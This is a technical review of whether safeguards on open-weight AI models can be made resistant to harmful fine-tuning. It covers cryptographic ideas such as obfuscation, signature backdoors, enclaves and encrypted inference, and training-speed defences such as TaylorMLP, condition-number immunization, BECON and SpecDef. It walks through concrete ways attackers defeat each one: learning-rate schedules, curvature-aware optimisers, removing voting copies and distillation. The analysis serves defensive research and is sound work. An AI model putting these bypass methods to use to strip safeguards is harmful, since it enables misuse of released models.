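The relevant budget is that of the most capable person willing to share a model with its safeguard removed, not that of a typical user. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of the people who try to remove it. If 300 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because people use the same methods and tools, and some who succeed will keep the result to themselves. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, so even a tiny proportion of capable and willing users would be enough.

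People who remove a model's safeguards often republish the result. The same paper reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and it links to searches for "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This number doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, because uploaders choose their own labels, several entries may be copies of one modified model in different formats, and many of the original models may have been too weak to do much harm.

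The person who publishes a modified model need not intend any harm. In METR's example, the biology start-up could have money, experts and private data, and would use them to improve the model for legitimate research. Anyone who downloaded its version would get those improvements without needing the same resources. A claim about attackers with $1,000 is therefore reliable only until somebody with more resources publishes a modified copy, and a developer who makes one should give it an expiry date or regularly check what others have released.

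## Checking which cryptographic assumptions survive an attacker who trains

Early cryptographic algorithms rested on informal arguments and, as Villa and colleagues recount, were considered secure until someone found a successful attack. Cryptographers ended this cycle by proving security from a few assumptions about keys, hard problems and attackers. A security game for model weights can copy the form of those proofs, but the conclusions follow only if the assumptions still hold when the attacker can read, run and retrain the model.

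| Assumption | In encryption | For released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | The attacker doesn't have it | The download contains everything inference needs |
| Security parameter | One more key bit doubles the attacker's search | No existing safeguard has shown such a setting |
| Hard problem | Randomly generated instances are hard | The model starts close to what the attacker wants |
| Polynomial time | Excludes trying every key | Allows training a new model from scratch |
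| All-or-nothing wins | The smallest leak counts as a win | Harm and loss come in degrees |
| All attackers | The proof covers every efficient algorithm | Proofs cover particular ways of training |

### The secret key

An attacker who has an encrypted message can't read it without the key, which is kept elsewhere. But a downloaded model has to produce answers on the attacker's machine, so the attacker gets everything needed to run it. Yang and colleagues point out that the key-generation step in TaylorMLP does nothing.

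*Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a classifier that works properly only when the input contains a secret pattern, which acts something like a key. The training penalises correct answers to inputs without the pattern, in the hope that fine-tuning won't remove this dependence. But every authorised user needs the pattern and can pass it on. An attacker with the weights can also search for another pattern that works, an attack the paper discusses.

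*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a real key while studying a different threat. In this threat, a dishonest company trains a model for a customer and hides a backdoor that lets it change the model's output by slightly changing the input. One of the paper's backdoors uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The network contains the public key, and its output changes when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Someone who reads every weight still can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor unless they can forge signatures.

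A secret in a published network can therefore stay hidden as long as nobody changes the network. Suppose a developer turned this backdoor into a lock, so that a model answered dangerous questions only if they came with a valid signature. Somewhere in the network, a gate would choose between two answers depending on the result of the signature check. An attacker who can edit weights could override that gate without forging a signature, so the hardness of forging signatures protects the lock only against attackers who are limited to choosing inputs.

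### What perfect obfuscation would leave

To stop such edits, the developer would have to make the network unreadable. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, define an ideal they call a virtual black box. For every efficient attacker A who reads the obfuscated program O(P), there has to be an efficient simulator S that can only put questions to P and still does about as well:

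|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with question access to P = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

If this holds, reading the code is no more useful than asking the program questions.

An ideally obfuscated language model would hide its weights and gradients, so nobody could fine-tune it directly. But an attacker could still query it privately without limit, train a copy on the answers, and fine-tune the copy. The protection would therefore be limited by the resources this distillation requires, which might be far more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning require. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* excludes attackers with the resources to distil the model or train one from scratch, so its threat model omits the main attack that even perfect obfuscation would permit.

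Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can reach the ideal for all programs. The idea is easiest to see with two programs:

- C contains two random strings, α and β. It outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input. It outputs 1 if that program turns α into β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get a 1, but someone who can only query the programs can't, because D needs a whole program as its input. If α has 100 bits, each guess at it succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so queries leave C practically indistinguishable from a program that always outputs zeros. Even scrambled code therefore reveals information that queries don't. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

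For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, the result needs no unproven assumption. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nearly all cryptography requires), it also covers obfuscators that have unlimited running time, need to hide only one bit, or may occasionally change the program's answer. If factoring is hard, it even covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, so restricting the obfuscator to shallow networks doesn't avoid the problem. These circuits closely resemble neural networks, since each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

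However, the theorem doesn't show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is contrived, and they leave open whether some restricted class of useful programs can be obfuscated. They also point out a trivial exception, which is any program that someone can learn exactly by querying it. The learned copy is a perfect obfuscation because it reveals nothing that the queries wouldn't. For the same reason, the easier a model is to distil, the less obfuscation can protect. A developer who claims to have obfuscated a model therefore needs a proof for that kind of model and an estimate of how hard it would be to distil.

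### A setting that makes attacks exponentially harder

Users of encryption can gain a lot of security with little extra computation. Changing from a 128-bit AES key to a 256-bit one adds about 40 per cent to the computation, because the cipher runs 14 rounds instead of 10, but roughly squares the number of operations needed for the best known attack.

The simplest backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper has a setting of this kind, n. It divides the input numbers into n groups, checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values, and compares the results with a random string of n bits. An ordinary input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while someone who knows the string can make an input pass by flipping at most n signs. With n = 100, an accidental match is practically impossible. But the network has to contain the string to check it, so anyone who reads the weights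 can trigger the backdoor, whatever the value of n.

Safeguards on weights also have adjustable settings, but these work much less well. In TaylorMLP, each extra term slows down honest users and gives the attacker another equation. TAR's developers could simulate longer attacks, but the compute they needed grew with the length of the attack. The multiplier in SpecDef looks more promising. It enlarges some of a layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input, and adds a second layer to cancel the effect on the output. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds, and that a larger multiplier slows training further without extra computation. But the same paper proves that an attacker who knows the method can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size.

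A developer who claims that a setting is a security parameter can test the claim by raising the setting in equal steps and recording how much computation the best known attack needs at each one. If the claim is true, each step multiplies that amount. If the attacker's computation only rises in proportion to the defender's, the safeguard favours whichever side has more computing power. If it hardly rises at all, the setting isn't a security parameter.

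### Hard in the worst case, easy from a pretrained start

Fitting even a three-unit neural network perfectly to arbitrary examples is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This worst-case result is not enough to base a safeguard on, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on the instances people actually generate. Most whole numbers, for example, are easy to start factoring (half of them are even), so cryptographers use only products of two large random primes.

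Goldwasser and colleagues use both kinds of assumption, for two backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who inspects the whole network. One relies directly on average-case hardness, in this case the difficulty of finding a large group of mutual acquaintances planted in an otherwise random social network. The other relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many random vectors y, each with a number

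z = γ · (y · s) + a small error, keeping only the part after the decimal point

where s is a secret vector and γ a fixed number. The task is to tell these values of z from random ones. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can solve random instances of this problem can also find short vectors in every lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The random instances are therefore at least as hard as the worst case of the lattice problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

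Nobody has given a reduction like this for fine-tuning. It would have to show that anyone who can quickly retrain a released model could also solve some problem believed to be hard. Known hardness results may even favor the attacker. One way to resist training would be to release a model stuck in a bad local minimum, a point with high loss where every small step increases the loss. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* rejects this strategy partly because such points are rare and computationally intractable to find, and partly because adding noise to the updates can move a model out of one. The attacker's problem is usually easier, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

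How close they lie is disputed. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all of a model's weights thousands of times, kept the 50 variants that scored best on a small set of questions, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. The method uses no gradients, yet it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With 2,000 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 large chips, it took 3.2 minutes to reach 70 per cent accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle. It achieved almost nothing on networks that hadn't been pretrained, and didn't help the smallest pretrained model. Gan and Isola conclude that the weights of large pretrained models are surrounded by variants that do well at particular tasks.

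Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed set of random numbers to the scores from which the model picks its next token, then used the same selection and voting. On a mathematics test, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7 per cent with the same number of trials. Voting alone, over ordinary varied answers from the original model, gave 77.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varied answers and voting, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested individual variants without a vote and found some that still did better on new questions in 12 of 18 models, but on average only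 a fifth of the variants that had looked best kept their advantage.

These experiments weaken the case for assuming that improving a pretrained model is hard, but they don't show that random search can defeat a safeguard, because none of them used harmful tasks or defended models. They also reveal a gap in claims about training steps. An attacker who only adjusts the output scores and takes a vote takes no training steps, so no lower bound on hitting time applies.

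### Polynomial time allows too much

The polynomial-time definition of an efficient attacker rules out trying every key, but not training a new model from scratch. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute needed for pretraining grows only as the square of the number of parameters. A useful security claim therefore needs to specify a concrete limit on the attacker's compute.

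The definition is also too lenient toward the defender. Barak and colleagues allow an obfuscated program to be polynomially larger than the original. Squaring the size would turn a model with 8 billion parameters into one with 6.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 130 exabytes at two bytes per parameter. The scheme would still count as efficient, even though the file would be too large to download.

Some games for models keep the polynomial-time attacker but add other limits. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that run on a user's own device with disguised weights. The attacker may use any polynomial-time strategy, but gets only a limited number of views of the disguised weights and of labelled examples, typically under 1 per cent of the original training set. The data limit prevents the attacker from winning easily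 by retraining. But the attacker collects those examples by querying a model on a device they own, so a developer who relies on the limit also has to explain what would stop them from collecting more.

### Partial success

In the encryption game, a scheme fails if it leaks any information. A released model can't meet this standard, because it has to reveal its behaviour to be useful.

The winning condition therefore has to draw a line somewhere on a scale. In Zhou and colleagues' game, the attacker builds a copy of the protected model and wins if

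accuracy of the copy ≥ accuracy of the original − δ

where δ is the shortfall the attacker can tolerate. If the original scores 90 per cent and δ is 5 percentage points, a copy that scores 85 per cent wins and one that scores 84 per cent loses, though a thief would find them about equally useful. A defence could thus go from always losing to always winning because of a one-point change.

Harmful fine-tuning has the same problem, and averages don't solve it. Suppose one defence holds every attack to a harm score just under the threshold, while another stops nine attacks in ten completely and fails on the tenth. The first has the better win rate but may allow more harm overall. Reporting the highest harm score reached at each budget would let readers apply their own threshold. It would also show whether a failed attack was still making progress when the budget ran out.

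### A network that gradient descent cannot change

A cryptographic reduction covers every efficient attacker because it treats the attacker as a black box and uses only the fact that the attacker wins. Proofs about training usually cover only one algorithm, such as gradient descent. In what looks like the strongest possible result of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network N can be rebuilt as a network N′ that gives the same answers and that no number of gradient descent steps will change, whatever the loss function.

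The construction is short:

1. Make three identical copies of N, all reading the same input.
2. Add one output unit that takes a majority vote of the three copies, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

Changing any single weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two still outvote it. Small changes to the voting unit's weights have no effect either. The unit outputs 1 if the three votes add up to at least 1.5, and since the copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Because no small change to any one weight affects the output, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero, so gradient descent never changes any of them. The new network is about three times the size of the old one, with one extra layer.

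The one-weight model illustrates both the theorem and its limits. Let the model output 1, the harmful answer, if its weight is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The developer releases three copies, each with a weight of 0.125, and a majority vote over their outputs. If the attacker raises one weight to 1, the votes are 1, 0, 0 and the output is still 0. Raising a second weight to 1 changes the votes to 1, 1, 0 and makes the output harmful. The attacker could also remove two copies and the vote, which leaves the original model.

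The proof is correct but covers only a narrow case, networks that produce yes-or-no outputs by comparing sums with thresholds. The slope of each unit in these networks is already zero nearly everywhere, so plain gradient descent would fail even without the copies. The copies handle the exceptional points where a tiny change would flip an answer. Language models use smoother functions so that people can train them, and they output probabilities instead of a single bit, so the vote would need adapting.

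"Every loss" must also mean every loss that depends on the weights only through the network's answers. AdamW, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at each step, regardless of the data. The theorem doesn't rule out that movement, although shrinking every copy equally might not change the answers.

The larger gap is the choice of attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a customer who fine-tunes a purchased model without suspecting a backdoor, and so has no reason to look for three copies of the same network. With open weights, the person doing the fine-tuning is the attacker and may have read a description of the defence. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who changes two copies together, adds random noise to all the weights, or removes the vote. The defence would protect against one algorithm, but every user would have to run a model three times as large, and harmless fine-tuning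 would fail too.

Experiments with ordinary backdoors also show that whether a backdoor survives training depends heavily on how the weights move. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that plain fine-tuning on clean data often left a backdoor working, but moving the weights a little further in the same direction greatly reduced its success. There is still little evidence about backdoors that can't be detected even by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether those can survive gradient descent, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one but didn't test whether it does.

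Anyone who claims that training can't change a model should therefore specify which changes to the weights the claim covers. Even a claim that covers all gradient descent leaves out most of what someone with a downloaded copy of the weights can do to them.

### Hardware that hides weights from its owner

Cryptography can do much more once the developer has a secret again. If the attacker never holds the weights in readable form, they can't fine-tune them directly, and the games for secrecy apply under roughly their usual assumptions. One way to keep the weights unreadable is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. This is a part of a chip that runs code and stores data out of reach of the device's owner and operating system. The secret is then a key inside the chip, and the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

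Using an enclave slows the model down. Zhou and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that ordinary enclaves have too little memory and computing power to run a whole language model. Recent designs therefore keep only light calculations in the enclave and send the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip, which the attacker can watch. To protect a weight matrix W, the enclave gives the chip a disguised version of it. The chip multiplies the input X by the disguised matrix, and the enclave corrects the result to get XW.

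Correctness is easy to achieve, but combining security with speed is hard. The enclave could hide W well by adding a completely random matrix R. It would then have to subtract XR from the result, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the enclave would save no work. A mask with a simple structure takes less work to remove. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the mask has rank 8, meaning that it is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, removing it takes about 65,000 multiplications per token instead of 17 million. But this structure also leaves part of W exposed.

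Zhou and colleagues show that several published schemes combine four kinds of mask that take little computation: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix. They prove that, under certain conditions, a combination is no easier to break than any of its parts, but this does not guarantee security if all the parts are weak. Their attack, Collapse, uses the public model the developer started from, several disguised copies of the weights, and under 1 per cent of the training data. It produced accurate copies of models protected by earlier schemes, including three from 2025.

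They then added two new kinds of mask, which on average reduced the attacker's copy to the accuracy expected from question access alone. But they tested this defence only against the existing version of Collapse, on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and do not claim it is secure in general. The result also uses question access as its baseline, so distillation remains possible.

The threat model also excludes side channels, such as timing or power use, through which an enclave can leak its secrets. It assumes that the attacker watches the computation but follows the protocol, which fits someone trying to steal the model better than someone trying to change its behavior. It leaves out confidential-computing chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, which extend the protected area to the graphics chip. These chips would remove the need to disguise the large multiplications, but only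 users who had them could run the model, and its security would also depend on Nvidia's design.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Encrypted computation needs no trusted chip. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the user compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so a user could run a model without seeing its weights. Both methods can rest on standard hardness assumptions, with cryptographic keys and a security parameter.

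Neither gives users an independent copy of the model, though. A joint calculation needs the developer, or servers acting for the developer, to help compute every answer. Some designs split the secret among several servers and fail if the operators combine their shares. With homomorphic encryption, the answer is also encrypted, and someone with the developer's key has to decrypt it. The developer can then limit the number of questions, as a company that hosts its model already can.

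Yang and colleagues reported in June 2025 that cryptographic inference takes orders of magnitude more resources than ordinary inference, too many for real-time or large-scale use of language models. PUMA, one system they cite, needed about five minutes in 2023 to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. That is roughly 10,000 times the 0.031 seconds measured for an unprotected Llama-3-8B in the TaylorMLP experiments, though on different hardware.

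Using encryption only while setting up the model would avoid much of this computation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a way to hide users' prompts from the company running the model by scrambling prompts and weights in matching ways. As future work, it suggests that the company could send the user encrypted weights, which the user would scramble and return without being able to read them. The slow encrypted calculation would then happen once per set-up instead of once per token. But the company would still run the model, so this helps with privacy more than with releasing weights.

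Functional encryption comes closer to a real release. The developer would encrypt the weights and issue a key for each permitted prompt, which would reveal the model's answer to that prompt and nothing else about the weights. To let users run any prompt without asking for a key, the developer would need obfuscation. The leading candidate is indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker goal than the virtual black box. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Barak and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, and cryptographers have built it in theory from well-studied assumptions.

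Obfuscation is nowhere near ready for language models. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) call it "far from practical" in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026. They estimate that they made one slow step, the conversion from functional encryption to obfuscation, at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, and decryption takes up nearly all the rest. Even if the improved step took a single cycle of a 4 GHz processor, the whole evaluation would take about eight quadrillion years. The security of their construction also depends partly on a new assumption they introduce, which researchers have had little time to attack.

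*Machina iO*, the roadmap of PSE, an Ethereum research group working on practical obfuscation, lists the project as 10 per cent complete and includes obfuscation at 64 bits or more among its goals for 2026. If this refers to input length, 64 bits is less than four tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000.

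## Trying to prove that harmful training will be slow

Cryptography protects weights only while the attacker can't read them, so a developer who publishes readable weights needs a different kind of proof. One option is to prove that harmful training would take a long time. This might be possible if the shape of the loss around the released weights forced every attack to take tiny steps. Several papers published between May 2025 and November 2026 pursue this idea.

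### Curvature and step size

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. With a single weight, curvature is one number. For example, the loss ½L(θ − 1)² has curvature L, where L no longer stands for the loss. Its slope is L(θ − 1), so a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the solution by 1 − ηL. At a rate of 1/L, one step lands exactly on the solution. Between 1/L and 2/L, each step overshoots but still ends closer than it began. Above 2/L, each step ends further away, and training diverges. The one-weight model had L = 1, which is why its training diverged at rates above 2. With L = 10⁶, it would diverge at any rate above 0.000002.

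A large model has a curvature for every pair of weights, because moving one weight can change the slope along another. The table of these numbers is called the Hessian, and its largest singular value is the size of the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The smoothness constant L is an upper limit on that value everywhere, so if the weights move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions, so the most sharply curved direction limits the step in every other direction too.

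### Steps that suffice and steps that every attack needs

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* builds on two standard formulas for the number of steps, k. Here d is the distance from the released weights to the solution, and ε is the target:

gradient descent: k = (L · d / ε)²

Nesterov's accelerated method: k = √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

The formula for gradient descent applies to any smooth loss and gives the number of steps until the slope has fallen to ε. Nesterov's method adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Its formula applies to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, and gives the number of steps until the loss is within ε of its minimum. A defender could try to raise d or L. The paper rejects raising d, which leaves only L, because pretrained weights already lie close to the solutions of many tasks and earlier attempts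 to push them further away failed.

According to the derivations in the paper's appendix, both formulas give numbers of steps that are always enough, so an attack may finish much sooner. Suppose L is 10⁶, the weight starts one unit from the solution, and the target is a loss within 0.005 of the minimum. Nesterov's formula gives 19,999 steps, but plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ needs only one. The "k ≥" in both formulas is therefore misleading, because it makes them look like lower bounds on the attacker's effort.

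If the defender raises L without changing the model's outputs, the solution may move closer to the released weights. The loss at release stays the same, say 0.5, so in the one-weight case d has to shrink as L grows. The changes in L and d cancel in Nesterov's formula, so it gives 19 steps for every value of L.

Nesterov's method is optimal in that no method using only gradients can do much better on every convex loss. This is a worst-case result, which means that for any such method there is some loss on which it is slow. But a certificate has to show that every attack in the family is slow on the loss of the model the developer actually released, which may be much easier to minimize. Rosati and colleagues draw the same distinction about one of their own theorems, which shows that an attack finishes within a certain time. They explain that a certificate would instead have to limit an attack's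 progress at every point along its path.

### The condition number

High curvature does slow training if it lies in a different direction from the one the attacker needs. A loss with two weights shows this:

loss = ½ · 10⁶ · u² + ½ (v − 1)²

The developer releases the model at u = 10⁻⁶ and v = 0, where the loss is almost exactly 0.5. The attacker needs to reduce the loss to 0.005, which means moving v most of the way to 1. But the loss is a million times as steep in u as in v, so a large step moves u much too far.

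| Learning rate | Steps to a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ throughout | 2.3 million |
| 1 throughout | never |
| 10⁻⁶ for one step, then 1 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ for u and 1 for v | 1 |

All four attacks start from the same release and follow the gradient. A proof that covers only constant learning rates could certify that an attack takes more than a million steps, while an attacker who changes the rate once needs two. Two steps wouldn't be enough for real networks, which have many different curvatures that also change during training.

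The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here a million, is called the condition number. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define an immunized model. The paper assumes an attacker who freezes the feature extractor, the part of a model that turns raw inputs into useful features, and trains a classifier on top. An immunized extractor makes the condition number of the harmful task much larger than it would be on the raw inputs, doesn't increase it for the harmless task, and preserves the model's performance on the latter.

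Their theory covers extractors that multiply the inputs by a matrix. Suppose the inputs have two features, with variances of 1 and 2 in the harmful data and 1 and 10,000 in the harmless data. An extractor that divides the second feature by 100 reduces that feature's variance by a factor of 10,000 in both datasets. The condition number of the harmful task then rises from 2 to 5,000, while that of the harmless task falls from 10,000 to 1. This extractor meets the definition even though the two datasets vary along the same directions in the same order, a case in which Zheng and colleagues suggest that no extractor can achieve both aims. It does so because the variances are in different proportions in the two datasets. The aims become incompatible if one dataset's variances are a fixed multiple of the other's, since any extractor then has the same effect on both condition numbers.

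The link to training speed is another standard result. If c is the condition number, then after t steps

distance² ≤ (1 − 1/c)ᵗ · starting distance²

With c = 5,000, this limit takes about 11,500 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. But it is again an upper limit on the remaining distance, so the attacker may get closer much faster.

Even as an informal measure of difficulty, the condition number applies only to an attacker who uses plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate. Another attacker could multiply the second feature by 100, or ignore the extractor and train on the raw inputs, which is the easier task that the definition uses for comparison. With a linear classifier and a squared loss, the attacker could calculate the best weights without any training steps. Zheng and colleagues prove that updates with their method increase the harmful task's condition number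 under certain conditions, but they don't prove a minimum number of attack steps. They also report that the method works on two kinds of deep image classifier, ResNet and ViT, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover these models.

### Plateaus

In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* made the same criticism of this inference, that a slowly falling upper limit doesn't prove slow training. Even with a high condition number, an attacker can make rapid progress straight away if the harmful loss is steep at the released weights. The paper argues that a defender also needs a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but its gradient is small.

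Its main theorem provides the lower limit that earlier work lacked. For plain gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, the remaining loss after t steps is at least

(1 − 1/c)³ᵗ · starting loss − a penalty for the gradients along the way

when c is above 2 and the learning rate isn't extremely small. Losses here are measured from the minimum, and each gradient adds to the penalty in proportion to its square. A similar formula covers smaller rates.

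The penalty as printed leaves out the gradient at the released weights, which must be a mistake. In the two-weight example, if v is already 1 and only u is wrong, one step at a rate of 10⁻⁶ brings the loss to zero, but the printed formula gives a positive minimum. Including the gradient fixes this.

Even the corrected theorem isn't a certificate, because nobody knows the later gradients until the attack has happened. With an extra argument, though, the same idea does give one. Let σ be the highest curvature anywhere, g the size of the gradient at release, and ε the target loss. If the loss is convex and the attacker never uses a learning rate above 2/σ, then

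number of steps ≥ σ · (loss at release − ε) / (2g²)

A step can lower a convex loss by at most the learning rate times the squared gradient. At learning rates below 2/σ the gradient never grows, so each step lowers the loss by at most 2g²/σ, where g is the size of the initial gradient. In the two-weight example, σ is 10⁶ and g² is 2, which gives a lower bound of about 124,000 steps. The fastest constant rate below the limit takes about 1.15 million steps, so the bound holds and is within a factor of ten of the true value. The bound rises with σ and falls with g, so high curvature and plateaus both increase it.

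Neither assumption holds for attacks on a language model, because the loss isn't convex and the attacker can use larger steps. The two-step attack in the table is outside this family because its second step uses a rate of 1. With AdamW, a small gradient can still produce a large update, because the optimizer scales each update by the size of recent gradients. Rosati and colleagues list similar gaps in the theory, noting that a certificate would need limits on step sizes and some control over how the model's curvature and features change during training.

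The paper's training method, BECON, pursues both aims at once. To create a plateau, it simulates a small step towards harm and penalises any drop in the harmful loss. To raise the condition number, it splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and computes a gradient for each. In an approximation of the Hessian that is practical to compute for a large model, the largest squared gradient is a lower bound on the highest curvature, and the smallest is an upper bound on the lowest curvature. BECON widens the gap between these two bounds.

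The two aims tend to conflict. A plateau requires a small average gradient, while the condition number improves when one group has a large gradient. Both can happen together if the gradients of different groups nearly cancel, but an attacker who trained only on the group with the large gradient might then find no plateau. The theorem covers neither this choice of data nor AdamW.

### Raising curvature without changing outputs

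*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* takes a more direct approach and raises the highest curvature by editing the weights. It first proves that this is possible. For many networks, some part of the Hessian is a product of three matrices, A, B and C, where B is one of the model's own weight matrices and the other two depend on the data and the rest of the network. Then

highest curvature ≥ s(A) · s(B) · s(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

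where s is the largest singular value. The cosines lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches most line up with those of the next. If they don't line up at all, the bound is zero and therefore useless. (The full theorem may use smaller singular values of A and C to get a better bound.) Otherwise, the defender can make the curvature as high as desired by raising s(B).

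The researchers checked the bound on tiny networks with random weights. In a three-layer network, raising s(B) from 10 to 1,000 increased the average bound from 3.4 to 309 and the actual curvature from 7.8 to 580. The tests measured the curvature of the network's output. To extend the result to the curvature of the loss, the proof assumes that the model still fits the attacker's data badly, so the bound describes the start of an attack better than its end.

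This lower bound on curvature is valid, but the paper converts curvature to training time using formulas for how many steps are sufficient. Fewer steps might also be enough, so the full argument doesn't certify that harmful training will be slow.

SpecDef relies on this theorem when it multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α and cancels the effect in added layers. In the one-weight model, the published weight was 0.125, and the attacker reached the harmful label, 1, in three steps at a learning rate of 0.5. Suppose the developer makes a similar change to that model by publishing two weights, 125 and 0.001, whose product is the output. The output is still 0.125, but the highest curvature rises from 1 to about 15,600. At the old rate of 0.5, the attacker's first step sends the output to about 6,800. An attacker who lowers the rate to 0.000064 gets almost exactly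 1 on the first step, which is faster than before the defence was added.

A large network has many more directions than the two-weight example, so raising a few of its singular values can also create the kind of mismatch that slowed training there. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested experimentally.

### How SpecDef performed

In the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. One attack retrained a version from which ELM had removed hazardous biology knowledge, and another trained the ordinary model on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A third used LoRA to train gpt-oss-20b on harmful answers. Each run stopped when the test score passed 60 per cent or when perplexity doubled, which the researchers counted as divergence. The table gives the average number of steps over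 three runs at the lowest learning rate tested.

| Attack | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 120 | 176, some diverged | 13, all diverged | 10, all diverged |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 293 | 33, some diverged | 13, some diverged | 10, all diverged |
| Harmful answers, gpt-oss-20b | 580 | 16, some diverged | 10, all diverged | not reported |

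With a multiplier of a million, every run on Llama diverged at all five learning rates. Even with a multiplier of a billion, the model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

The "some diverged" entries are less encouraging. With a multiplier of 10,000, the Llama runs on harmful answers lasted 13 steps on average. At least one of the three didn't diverge, so it must have stopped because its harm score passed 60 per cent. An attacker who kept that run would have succeeded in at most 20 steps, compared with 293 without the defence. The same happened at four of the five learning rates. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 let at least one run succeed within about 20 steps instead of 580.

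The clearest case comes from combining SpecDef with an older defence, RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, an attack on RepNoise alone reached a harm score of only 10 per cent after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at a multiplier of 1,000, the attack passed 60 per cent in about 40 steps, and no run diverged. The paper acknowledges that raising curvature can speed up an attack because it also makes the gradients larger, and describes SpecDef as a defence only at high multipliers. It suggests starting with a multiplier of one divided by the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns, which is one million for a rate of 10⁻⁶.

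The number of treated layers also matters. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, applying a multiplier of 1,000 to all 48 matrices that link images to text prevented a LoRA attack from restoring nude images. Applying the same multiplier to one randomly chosen matrix gave no protection. A detector counted an average of 408 instances of nudity, compared with 311 for the unprotected model after the same attack.

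An obvious way to attack a defence based on curvature is to use an optimiser that responds to it. In the biology test, every run with Sophia diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, and every run with AdaHessian at 10,000. At its best learning rate, Muon took 316 steps without SpecDef but only 140 with a multiplier of 1,000, and no run diverged. At 100,000, every run with Muon diverged. None of the three overcame SpecDef at high multipliers, although an attacker could have tried other settings.

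The experiments don't rule out attacks at lower learning rates. The researchers tested only the range in which the undefended model learned, since rates below 10⁻⁶ had achieved too little in 510 steps. In the one-weight example, though, the successful attack on the defended model used a rate nearly 8,000 times lower than the original. The researchers argue that such small updates have no numerical effect, but this depends partly on how the attacker stores the weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. In a 32-bit format, the limit is about 65,000 times lower.

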